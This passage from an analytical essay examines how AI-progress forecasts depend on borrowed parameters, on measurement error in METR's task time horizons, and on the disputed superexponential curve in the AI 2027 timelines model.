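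With the averaged exponents, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, add up nine doublings, and find that progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. The 4.5 months comes from an outside estimate and is given without a range. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and all nine take about 29 months.

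The exponents affect the answer even more. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which implies that researchers are more productive per head in a larger group. The GATE paper uses a labour exponent of only 0.4, based on Stockfish. It also says that estimates of the ratio r are usually more reliable than estimates of the separate exponents. If λ is 0.4 and r stays at Chan and colleagues' value, β is about 0.29, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about four and a half years instead of 17 months.

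Plausible errors in λ and β could bring r itself down to 1. Lowering λ by 15% and raising β by 18% makes both 1.19. For the sub-field with a central estimate of 1.2, changes of 9% in each are enough. Chan and colleagues also point to errors that don't average out. Compute grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover, which probably makes r look too high for a future with a fixed supply of compute. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, which could make r too low.

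Cunningham and colleagues take a shortcut that avoids estimating the exponents separately. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both tripled every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so tripling is a sensible figure for effort. But the result depends directly on the estimate of algorithmic progress:

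| Algorithmic gain per year | r if research effort doubles yearly | r if research effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The choice can reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

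where e is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when the logarithm of effective compute rises by 1. With r = 1, research effort has to rise by about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Claude models, which had improved by about 16 points since early 2025. That is roughly 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the condition doesn't yet hold.

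If algorithms have improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the same 9% satisfies the condition. A fair comparison would also need a figure for the growth of research effort across the whole development process, because the tenfold estimate covers all of it. Even so, published estimates differ enough to change whether the condition is met. Cunningham and colleagues present their calculation as very rough.

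"Returns to research" can mean returns to research labour or to research spending. GATE starts from labour estimates of about 1.25 for software, covering fields such as computer vision and computer chess. It divides the labour exponent of 0.4 by 1.25 to get 0.32 for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. But GATE's equation uses spending, and it assumes that doubling research spending far less than doubles labour, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14. The ratio in the equation is therefore 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. Growth of 20% a year in the number of researchers would sustain efficiency growth of 25%, whereas the same growth in spending would sustain only about 9%. Both ratios may be right, but someone who applied 1.25 to spending would forecast almost three times as much growth.

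There is a similar mismatch in what counts as better software. Chan and colleagues explain that the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run. Existing estimates of r for AI research instead measure how efficiently companies train models. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for running and training efficiency.

### Whether labour can replace compute

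All of these calculations leave open how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Modellers often describe this with ρ, the parameter that GATE uses for tasks in the economy. If ρ is negative, unlimited labour speeds up research only to a limit:

maximum speed-up = s^(1/ρ)

Here s is the weight of compute in the formula. If compute and labour have equal weights, s is 0.5, and ρ = −0.2 gives a limit of 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports about 30 for the same ρ, and quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

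Small changes in ρ can greatly change the limit on the speed-up, which is about 1,000-fold at ρ = −0.1 and twofold at ρ = −1. Without a better source, a modeller might borrow an estimate from the rest of the economy. GATE cites a survey of such estimates whose range corresponds to ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, and uses −0.65 for tasks across the economy. Applied to AI research, −0.65 would limit the speed-up to about threefold, while the full range would give limits from just under twofold to about a hundredfold. There is little reason to think that researchers and chips combine in the same way as workers across the economy, and even if they did, the borrowed range would rule out very little.

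In 2025, Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the parameter for AI research directly, from how changes in relative prices affected the mix of labour and compute. Their evidence weighs against a software-driven explosion only if experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A better estimate would need a different kind of data, so Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much progress each team makes. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be much cheaper, but it would still rely on guesses, made by managers instead of modellers.

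### Inputs that the modellers call guesses

GATE describes its maximum possible gain in software efficiency as highly speculative and offers three arguments for it. A calculation about image recognition suggests room for a ten-billion-fold improvement, and a comparison with the computation a human performs in 30 years suggests a trillionfold. The third argument is that algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and could reasonably do so again. The documentation gives the default maximum as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, with a range from 50 to 100 million. With a maximum of 50, software would reach its ceiling before improving a hundredfold, while with a maximum of 100 million, its efficiency would still be growing at three-quarters of the unrestricted rate after a hundredfold improvement.

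GATE also acknowledges that it has only weak evidence for how much less compute partial automation needs than full automation. For the compute needed to automate every task, it takes a rough central estimate of 10^36.5 operations from Cotra and allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41. This keeps the wide range, but the units may not match. Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, whereas GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025 and doesn't mention a conversion. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same requirement would be 243 times smaller in 2025 units, a difference of about two years if effective compute grows twelvefold annually.

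Among the borrowed inputs, world output, the size of the labour force and the price of a leading AI chip are known well enough that better figures would hardly change the results. The other inputs are less certain. Epoch AI tells users to treat GATE's output as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own predictions. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

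Even an expert may struggle to tell which borrowed value caused a result. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer says that GATE's 95th-percentile settings gave a much less aggressive takeoff than his median expectation, and that he couldn't tell which parameters differed from those in earlier models.

The weakest inputs to the AI Futures Model are estimates of how one kind of skill corresponds to another. Time horizon is the best-measured series in the model, but it doesn't measure skill at selecting experiments. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the modellers pick a time horizon and guess that it corresponds to a certain level of that skill. He would rather extrapolate measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, but no good studies have tracked this every six months for several years.

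### The Full Takeoff Model with new inputs

With the parameter values Davidson chose in 2023, the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's modellers say that updating it for newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithmic efficiency had both grown faster than Davidson expected. The equations were the same, so the shift of about a decade came from the inputs.

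In a simplified calculation, a ten-billion-fold gap in effective compute takes about 14 years to close if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and about nine years if it grows twelvefold. In the full model, earlier automation would then speed up research and shorten the wait further.

The episode partly supports borrowing estimates. Davidson's inputs were separate numbers with stated meanings, so others could replace them when better data arrived and see what changed. If he had adjusted them all together until the model gave a plausible date, nobody could have updated one without having to readjust the others. But the episode also shows the danger of treating a recent growth rate as constant. A range that reflected only the measurement error in the old rate would have missed most of the shift, because the rate had changed or the original figure had been wrong.

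Hansen and Heckman's objection applies more strongly to returns to research (r) than to algorithmic progress. An estimate of algorithmic progress carries over reasonably well to a new model as long as compute keeps growing and the model defines efficiency in the same way. But r can be above or below 1 depending on whether research effort is measured in authors, staff or money, and on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. A modeller who borrows r therefore also has to use the definitions behind it and its full interval.

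Faster growth in compute and algorithms also does not change how much effective compute AGI needs. Davidson's median estimate was about 10^36 operations. A model can use up-to-date growth rates and still rely on a threshold estimated from the human brain in 2020.

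## Measurement error in the trend the models start from

The doubling formula's starting horizon and growth rate come from METR's time horizons, and the AI Futures Model uses the same series to set its threshold. METR estimates each time horizon by fitting a curve to an AI system's passes and failures on about 230 tasks. Errors in these estimates carry over to the forecast dates, and some shift the dates far more than others.

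### From passes and failures to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon and timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. METR publishes current values on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length. An AI system tries each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

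METR assumes that a system's chance of success, p, falls with task length, t, along a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits two numbers for each system. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The second, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the other horizon that METR publishes:

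80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A system with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope (β) of 1 should pass 67% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 33% at four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a β of 0.5 the 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes, and with a β of 2 it would be an hour. The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from the 50% horizon and β, not measured separately. METR warned in a January 2026 note on the limits of the method that doing better on hard tasks can even lower a system's 80% horizon, because the curve becomes shallower.

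The fitted values are the ones that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a system's horizon with a bootstrap, which resamples its data to see how much the answer changes. It draws task families at random from the 80 or so in the suite, so that some come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The published interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It is a confidence interval for one system's horizon on tasks of this kind and doesn't give a range for the next system's horizon.

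Task length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. METR found that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore add little precision to the estimated time horizon, but a different set of tasks could change the estimate considerably.

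The intervals become very wide when a system passes most of the tasks, because few failures remain to show where the curve falls. METR (2026), in its January release of a larger task suite, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and says she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or almost two years of progress at a doubling time of six and a half months.

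### How much the analyst's choices matter

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depend on choices that another analyst might reasonably have made differently. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the task suite and therefore most sensitive to those choices.

METR considers task selection the most important source of error, one that often changes a measured time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. If most of the tasks at one length happen to suit a particular system, its measured horizon rises.

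A few tasks can greatly change a system's measured time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained a system on those tasks. Leaving them out changes most 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at optimisation problems such as those in RE-Bench.

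The assumed shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizons. A logistic curve gives a capable system almost no chance of failing a very short task, but systems occasionally fail them. A failure to which the curve gives a probability of 0.1% counts about ten times as heavily against the fit as one with a probability of 50%. A few such failures therefore make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

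METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR also tried about ten other methods, including curves that allow more failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same β for every system best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that the suite has too few tasks to estimate β separately for each system.

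Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable systems.

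METR can't remove the noise, so it added more, measured the effect, and extrapolated back to estimate the result without noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR puts little trust in the exact figure and can't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

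The last problem was a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Until March 2026, the procedure included a regularisation term, a penalty that pulled β towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length for strong systems, which pass most tasks, and at a shorter one for weak systems, which fail most tasks. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

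The published intervals cover only some of these errors:

| Source of error | Effect on recent systems | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Luck in repeated attempts | Less than the choice of tasks | Yes |
| Leaving out public tasks | 50% horizon 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Partly, through the resampling of tasks |
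| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower, 80% horizon up to 100% higher | No |
| Noise in human times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower, 80% horizon perhaps 20% higher | No |
| Regularisation mistake | 50% horizon up to 20% lower after correction | No |

METR points out that most of the alternative results still lie within the published intervals. That is reassuring about any single choice, but uncertainty from task selection already accounts for the intervals' full width, so other errors would widen them. Suppose task selection contributes an error of one doubling in either direction and an independent source contributes half a doubling. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 1.12 doublings, only 12% wider than before. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty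 in the human times widened the intervals for horizons by a similar amount, 14%.

More importantly, most of METR's alternatives lower recent 50% horizons, so an interval that allowed for them should shift down as well as widen. The AI Futures Model starts from the 80% horizon. Most of the corrections raise that horizon, so the model's starting point may be too low by as much as one doubling.

### Which errors change the growth rate

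On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year. An error that multiplies every system's horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If the people METR timed all took 50% longer than the professionals they represent, every measured horizon would be 1.5 times its correct value, but the doubling time would still be right. With a threshold fixed in professionals' hours, correcting the error would make the forecast date later by 0.58 doublings, or about four months at a doubling time of seven months.

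Errors in the human times could easily be that large. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires know less about a task's background than someone who does similar work every day. But METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises horizons by 28–47%. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nobody can combine these corrections with much confidence, but they mostly affect the level of the line.

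The systems are also tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all of their measured horizons. For this reason, a METR researcher considers comparisons between systems somewhat more precise than the individual horizon estimates, though not precise enough to tell whether one system is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

Errors that differ randomly from system to system affect the slope, but they tend to cancel when the data include many systems over a long period. Suppose eleven systems are released at regular intervals over three years, and each measurement has an independent error of up to a factor of two either way. If the true doubling time is four months, the measured growth rate is uncertain by roughly 10%. With five systems over one year, the uncertainty is roughly 40%.

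The most damaging errors are those that grow with the horizon, because adding more systems and attempts doesn't average them out. One example is noise in the human times. METR's correction for it cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% but makes little difference to systems before Opus 4.5. That removes about two-thirds of a doubling from the end of the trend. If the doubling time were calculated from only the first and last points, the correction would lengthen it by about 6% for a trend that covered eleven doublings, but by about 19% for one that covered four.

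The human completion times are least reliable for the long tasks. METR acknowledges that only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have times from people who completed them. METR's January note on limitations argues that errors in task length can't change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. But the note also includes an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR consistently misjudged the lengths of the long tasks, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

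ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the first part of this, since doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis is a pseudonymous blog post whose code was almost entirely written by AI, and it doesn't test for one possible bias. If METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

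### Three doubling times from one series

METR fitted the trend from three starting years, using both the original suite of 170 tasks (Time Horizon 1.0) and the larger suite of 228 tasks that replaced it in January 2026 (Time Horizon 1.1). The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals. The last column applies the newer doubling times to the earlier example of a milestone seven doublings away.

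| First year in the fit | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, newer suite | Seven doublings at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 45 months |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 30 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 20 months |

METR didn't retest the earliest systems on the newer suite, so the 197-day figure combines old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later systems. All of the figures predate the correction of the regularisation mistake, which had stretched the trend at both ends, making the doubling times slightly too short.

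The interval for the fit from 2023, 107 to 161 days, contains neither of the other two doubling times on the newer suite. It describes how much the estimate might change with different tasks, but not with a different starting year. A forecaster who uses it as the full range for the doubling time has therefore already chosen to fit the trend only from 2023. Estimating measurement error doesn't settle that choice, which depends partly on whether growth has followed a single exponential.

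Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, doubts that the most recent points can settle the question either. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the jump could be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

The change of task suite also made the trend steeper. The doubling time fitted from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. It still considers the new suite an improvement. The new suite has more than twice as many long tasks,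 and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured this change using seven systems that METR had tested on both suites. He plotted the logarithm of each system's new horizon against the logarithm of its old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

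At that slope, each doubling on the older suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the newer one. Dividing the older suite's doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's 131 days for the newer suite. Both numbers come from METR's results for largely the same systems, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Across the whole interval for the slope, the converted doubling time ranges from 119 to 162 days.

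Seven systems are too few to say much more. Costa calculates that a sample this size would reliably detect a slope different from 1 only if the difference were about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. When he left out one system at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, which they aren't. The estimate is good enough to show that results from different suites shouldn't be plotted together without adjustment, but it isn't precise enough to convert between them accurately.

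### Longer tasks and open-ended work

The second suite soon ran out of difficult tasks as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could already do almost everything in it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new METR evaluations of public models. The updated suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: OpenAI's GPT-6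 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the earlier fits from 2023 and 2024. But the tasks have changed again, and the previous change moved the doubling time by a fifth. To measure how much of any difference comes from the new tasks, METR would need results on both suites for many systems, including older ones.

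The open-ended tasks suggest that the horizon may not measure everything a forecast needs. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's earlier suites contain work that a program can check, and AI developers can train systems intensively on that kind of work.

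Weaker performance on other kinds of work doesn't by itself make the trend wrong. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks, but the trends in other fields were similarly exponential. If the gap stays constant, a forecaster can use the same doubling time and add the doublings that vision tasks need to reach the current software horizon. A hundredfold gap adds 6.6 doublings, which take 19 to 43 months at the doubling times in the table.

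A gap that keeps growing would bias the slope. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. He writes that, at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If this continues, a model anchored to METR's trend will forecast the automation of real research too early, however precisely METR measures its own tasks. But the data cover only four months at one company, so they have the same weakness as any other doubling time estimated from a short period. The result is still a reason to collect such data for longer and, in the meantime, to treat METR's slope as an upper estimate for messy work.

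### Too few systems with both horizons and compute

The AI Futures Model depends on how horizons rise with effective compute, so it requires figures for both. Costa audited 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a public METR horizon.

Costa warns against treating the missing figures as random, because they differ between open-weight systems (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) and closed ones. All 35 open-weight systems in the sample have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. The relationship between compute and horizon is therefore least visible for the newest closed systems, which matter most to a forecast.

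Modellers can work around the gap by estimating the two growth rates separately and dividing one by the other. But the two rates may then describe different groups of systems. If the companies that keep their compute secret have increased it faster than the rest, this method overstates how productive each tenfold increase in compute was.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's programme. These results share tasks and methods, so comparing them can't reveal an error that affects all of METR's horizons. Detecting one would require a second organisation to measure many of the same systems over several years with its own tasks.

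The audit is a single-author preprint, and its 62 systems are a selection, so more than seven systems may have both figures. Costa used only horizons from the newer suite. METR's update log for 2025 includes several open-weight systems, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. A modeller could enlarge the sample with those earlier measurements, but would have to convert between the two suites using a slope that is itself estimated from seven systems.

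## What agreement with past figures shows

With so few data points, modellers can't estimate all of their parameters from the trend. They adjust some parameters until the model reproduces a few past figures, such as the current time horizon or the recent doubling time. This agreement is a good reason to trust the forecast only if a wrong model would probably have failed to match those figures.

### Parameters and the figures they match

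In the doubling formula, only H₀ and T affect past horizons. Suppose the horizon was 15 minutes in January 2024 and an hour in January 2025 (invented figures). A doubling time of six months reproduces both exactly, but any other pair of rising figures would also have a doubling time that fits it exactly. The fit couldn't have failed, so it isn't evidence that growth is exponential.

A third figure can show that the formula is wrong. The fitted formula implies a horizon of just under four minutes in January 2023. If the measured value was 30 seconds, growth wasn't a steady exponential. But the modeller can then fit all three figures by adding a third parameter that lets each doubling take longer than the last, which again leaves no figure to test the formula against.

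Suppose a correct model would match a past figure 90% of the time. If a wrong but flexible model would match it 80% of the time, a match multiplies the odds in favour of the correct model by only about 1.1. If the figure played no part in the fitting and a wrong model would match it only 10% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by nine.

Some parameters don't affect past figures. The threshold H* is one, since every past horizon would be the same whether a superhuman programmer needs a horizon of a month or a century. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even a close fit to the available data is no evidence for one value over another.

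Economists use a stricter form of matching called the method of simulated moments. The researcher picks summary figures from the data, called moments, such as an average growth rate or the typical size of fluctuations. They run the model many times with trial parameter values and calculate the same figures from the runs. They then search for the values that minimize the gaps between the simulated and real figures, giving more weight to figures that are measured precisely. The method gives each parameter a standard error, which is small if a slight change in the parameter would noticeably worsen the match.

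When a model has fewer parameters than there are past figures to fit, the gaps that remain after fitting can be used to test it. Suppose horizons doubled twice in one year and three times in the next, and each count has a standard error of 0.3. A model with constant growth has one parameter, and its best value is 2.5 doublings a year, with a standard error of about 0.2. The model misses both counts by 0.5. If growth were constant, gaps this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the model looks wrong, and the standard error of 0.2 means little. Adding a second parameter, for acceleration, would make the model fit both counts exactly, so no gaps would remain to test it.

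### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The timelines model for *AI 2027* had no such test. Its modellers forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, extended it to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, and added a few months to make the system fast and cheap. Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

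In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The modellers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In December they answered at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Much of the dispute concerns a "superexponential" curve, to which the modellers gave 45% of the probability. They described it in words: each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is

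t = T₀ × [1 + (1−α) + (1−α)² + … + (1−α)^(n−1)] = (T₀/α) × [1 − (1−α)^n]

As n increases, (1−α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T₀/α. The modellers' central value for T₀ was 4.5 months, which gives 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. All the doublings, however many there are, fit between April 2025 and January 2029. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

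At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that the formula no longer gives meaningful values, and titotal got a complex number when using it to calculate the horizon for 2030.

The limit T₀/α contains neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. The table compares the curve with a constant doubling time, using 2,000 working hours a year and ignoring any speed-up from AI doing research.

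| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

The modellers' thresholds differed by a factor of 80. With a constant doubling time, this would separate their dates by more than two years, but with the superexponential curve it separates them by less than eight months. The starting horizon also has little effect on the most likely date. According to titotal, a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

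The AI Futures Project accepts the algebra but rejects the nanosecond test. Its modellers think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. A system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the curve would reach infinity after about 163 years instead of 45 months.

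This is a good answer to the nanosecond objection, but it doesn't make the threshold matter more, and the date still depends heavily on α. With the same first doubling, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months if α is 5% and after 30 months if it is 15%. The original model set α to 10% and gave it no range.

### The case for accelerating doublings

One of the modellers' original arguments for the superexponential curve was that the delay between finishing an AI system and releasing it seemed to have shrunk, from a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. But METR dates systems by their public release. If the earlier systems were ready long before their release, progress between them and the later ones took longer than the chart shows. titotal pointed this out, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

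Another argument for superexponential growth was that horizons seemed to have grown faster since 2024. titotal replied that this could equally be the start of a new, faster exponential or a one-off gain from training AI systems to act more independently. The AI Futures Project agrees that the speed-up is weak evidence and relies instead on conceptual arguments, mainly that horizons will eventually become infinite. Its modellers now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

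They also argue that long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, so AI might go from one-year to two-year tasks more easily than from one-hour to two-hour tasks. titotal doubts this because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. There is no data on year-long tasks to settle the question.

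Lifland tried to estimate α by judging how much harder some increases in the horizon are than others, without looking at what his answers implied. He got an α of about 7% by comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and about 30% by comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years. For the project's next model he chose a median of 8%, partly because 30% fits past horizons badly. Past figures can therefore rule out an extreme value of α, but his choice of 8% still rests mainly on his intuition about tasks that no AI system has yet attempted.

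### Different futures from the same 11 points

To show how little past data narrow down forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to the 11 horizons METR had published by then. Both have three adjustable parameters and grow faster than exponentially. One is the curve with shrinking doubling times, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", adds a gentler acceleration to ordinary exponential growth. The curves fit the data almost equally well, but for 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

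titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust, while endorsing none of them:

| Story | Date for a 1.5-month horizon | Date for a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter, and the earliest systems don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
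| The faster growth of 2024–2025 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress accelerates gently ("quadexp") | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off after recent gains | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project agrees with this demonstration and says the demonstration would have fitted well on the project's own blog. It disagrees with titotal about what to do next. titotal recommends plans that would work in many different futures, and thinks precise yearly forecasts encourage overconfidence. The modellers reply that people make decisions that depend on dates anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

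titotal also objects to the number of parameters. The simpler method had about nine in total and the more complicated one about five more, against 11 data points. The modellers answer that leaving out a process they consider important would only force them to adjust for it by intuition later. They have a point, because they set most of these parameters by judgement instead of fitting them, so the model can't have overfitted the 11 points. But for the same reason, those points provide little support for the values they chose.

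A new data point can also be ambiguous. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 26 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The doubling time was about seven months if measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, in line with the long-run trend. It was just over five months if measured from the start of April, when the forecast was published and the simulations began, and that is between the long-run trend and the faster recent one.

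### A backcast that exposed a mistake

A forecaster can also run a model backwards from its starting date and compare the result with what happened, which modellers call a backcast. titotal did this for the part of the *AI 2027* model that describes how AI speeds up AI research. The model multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by

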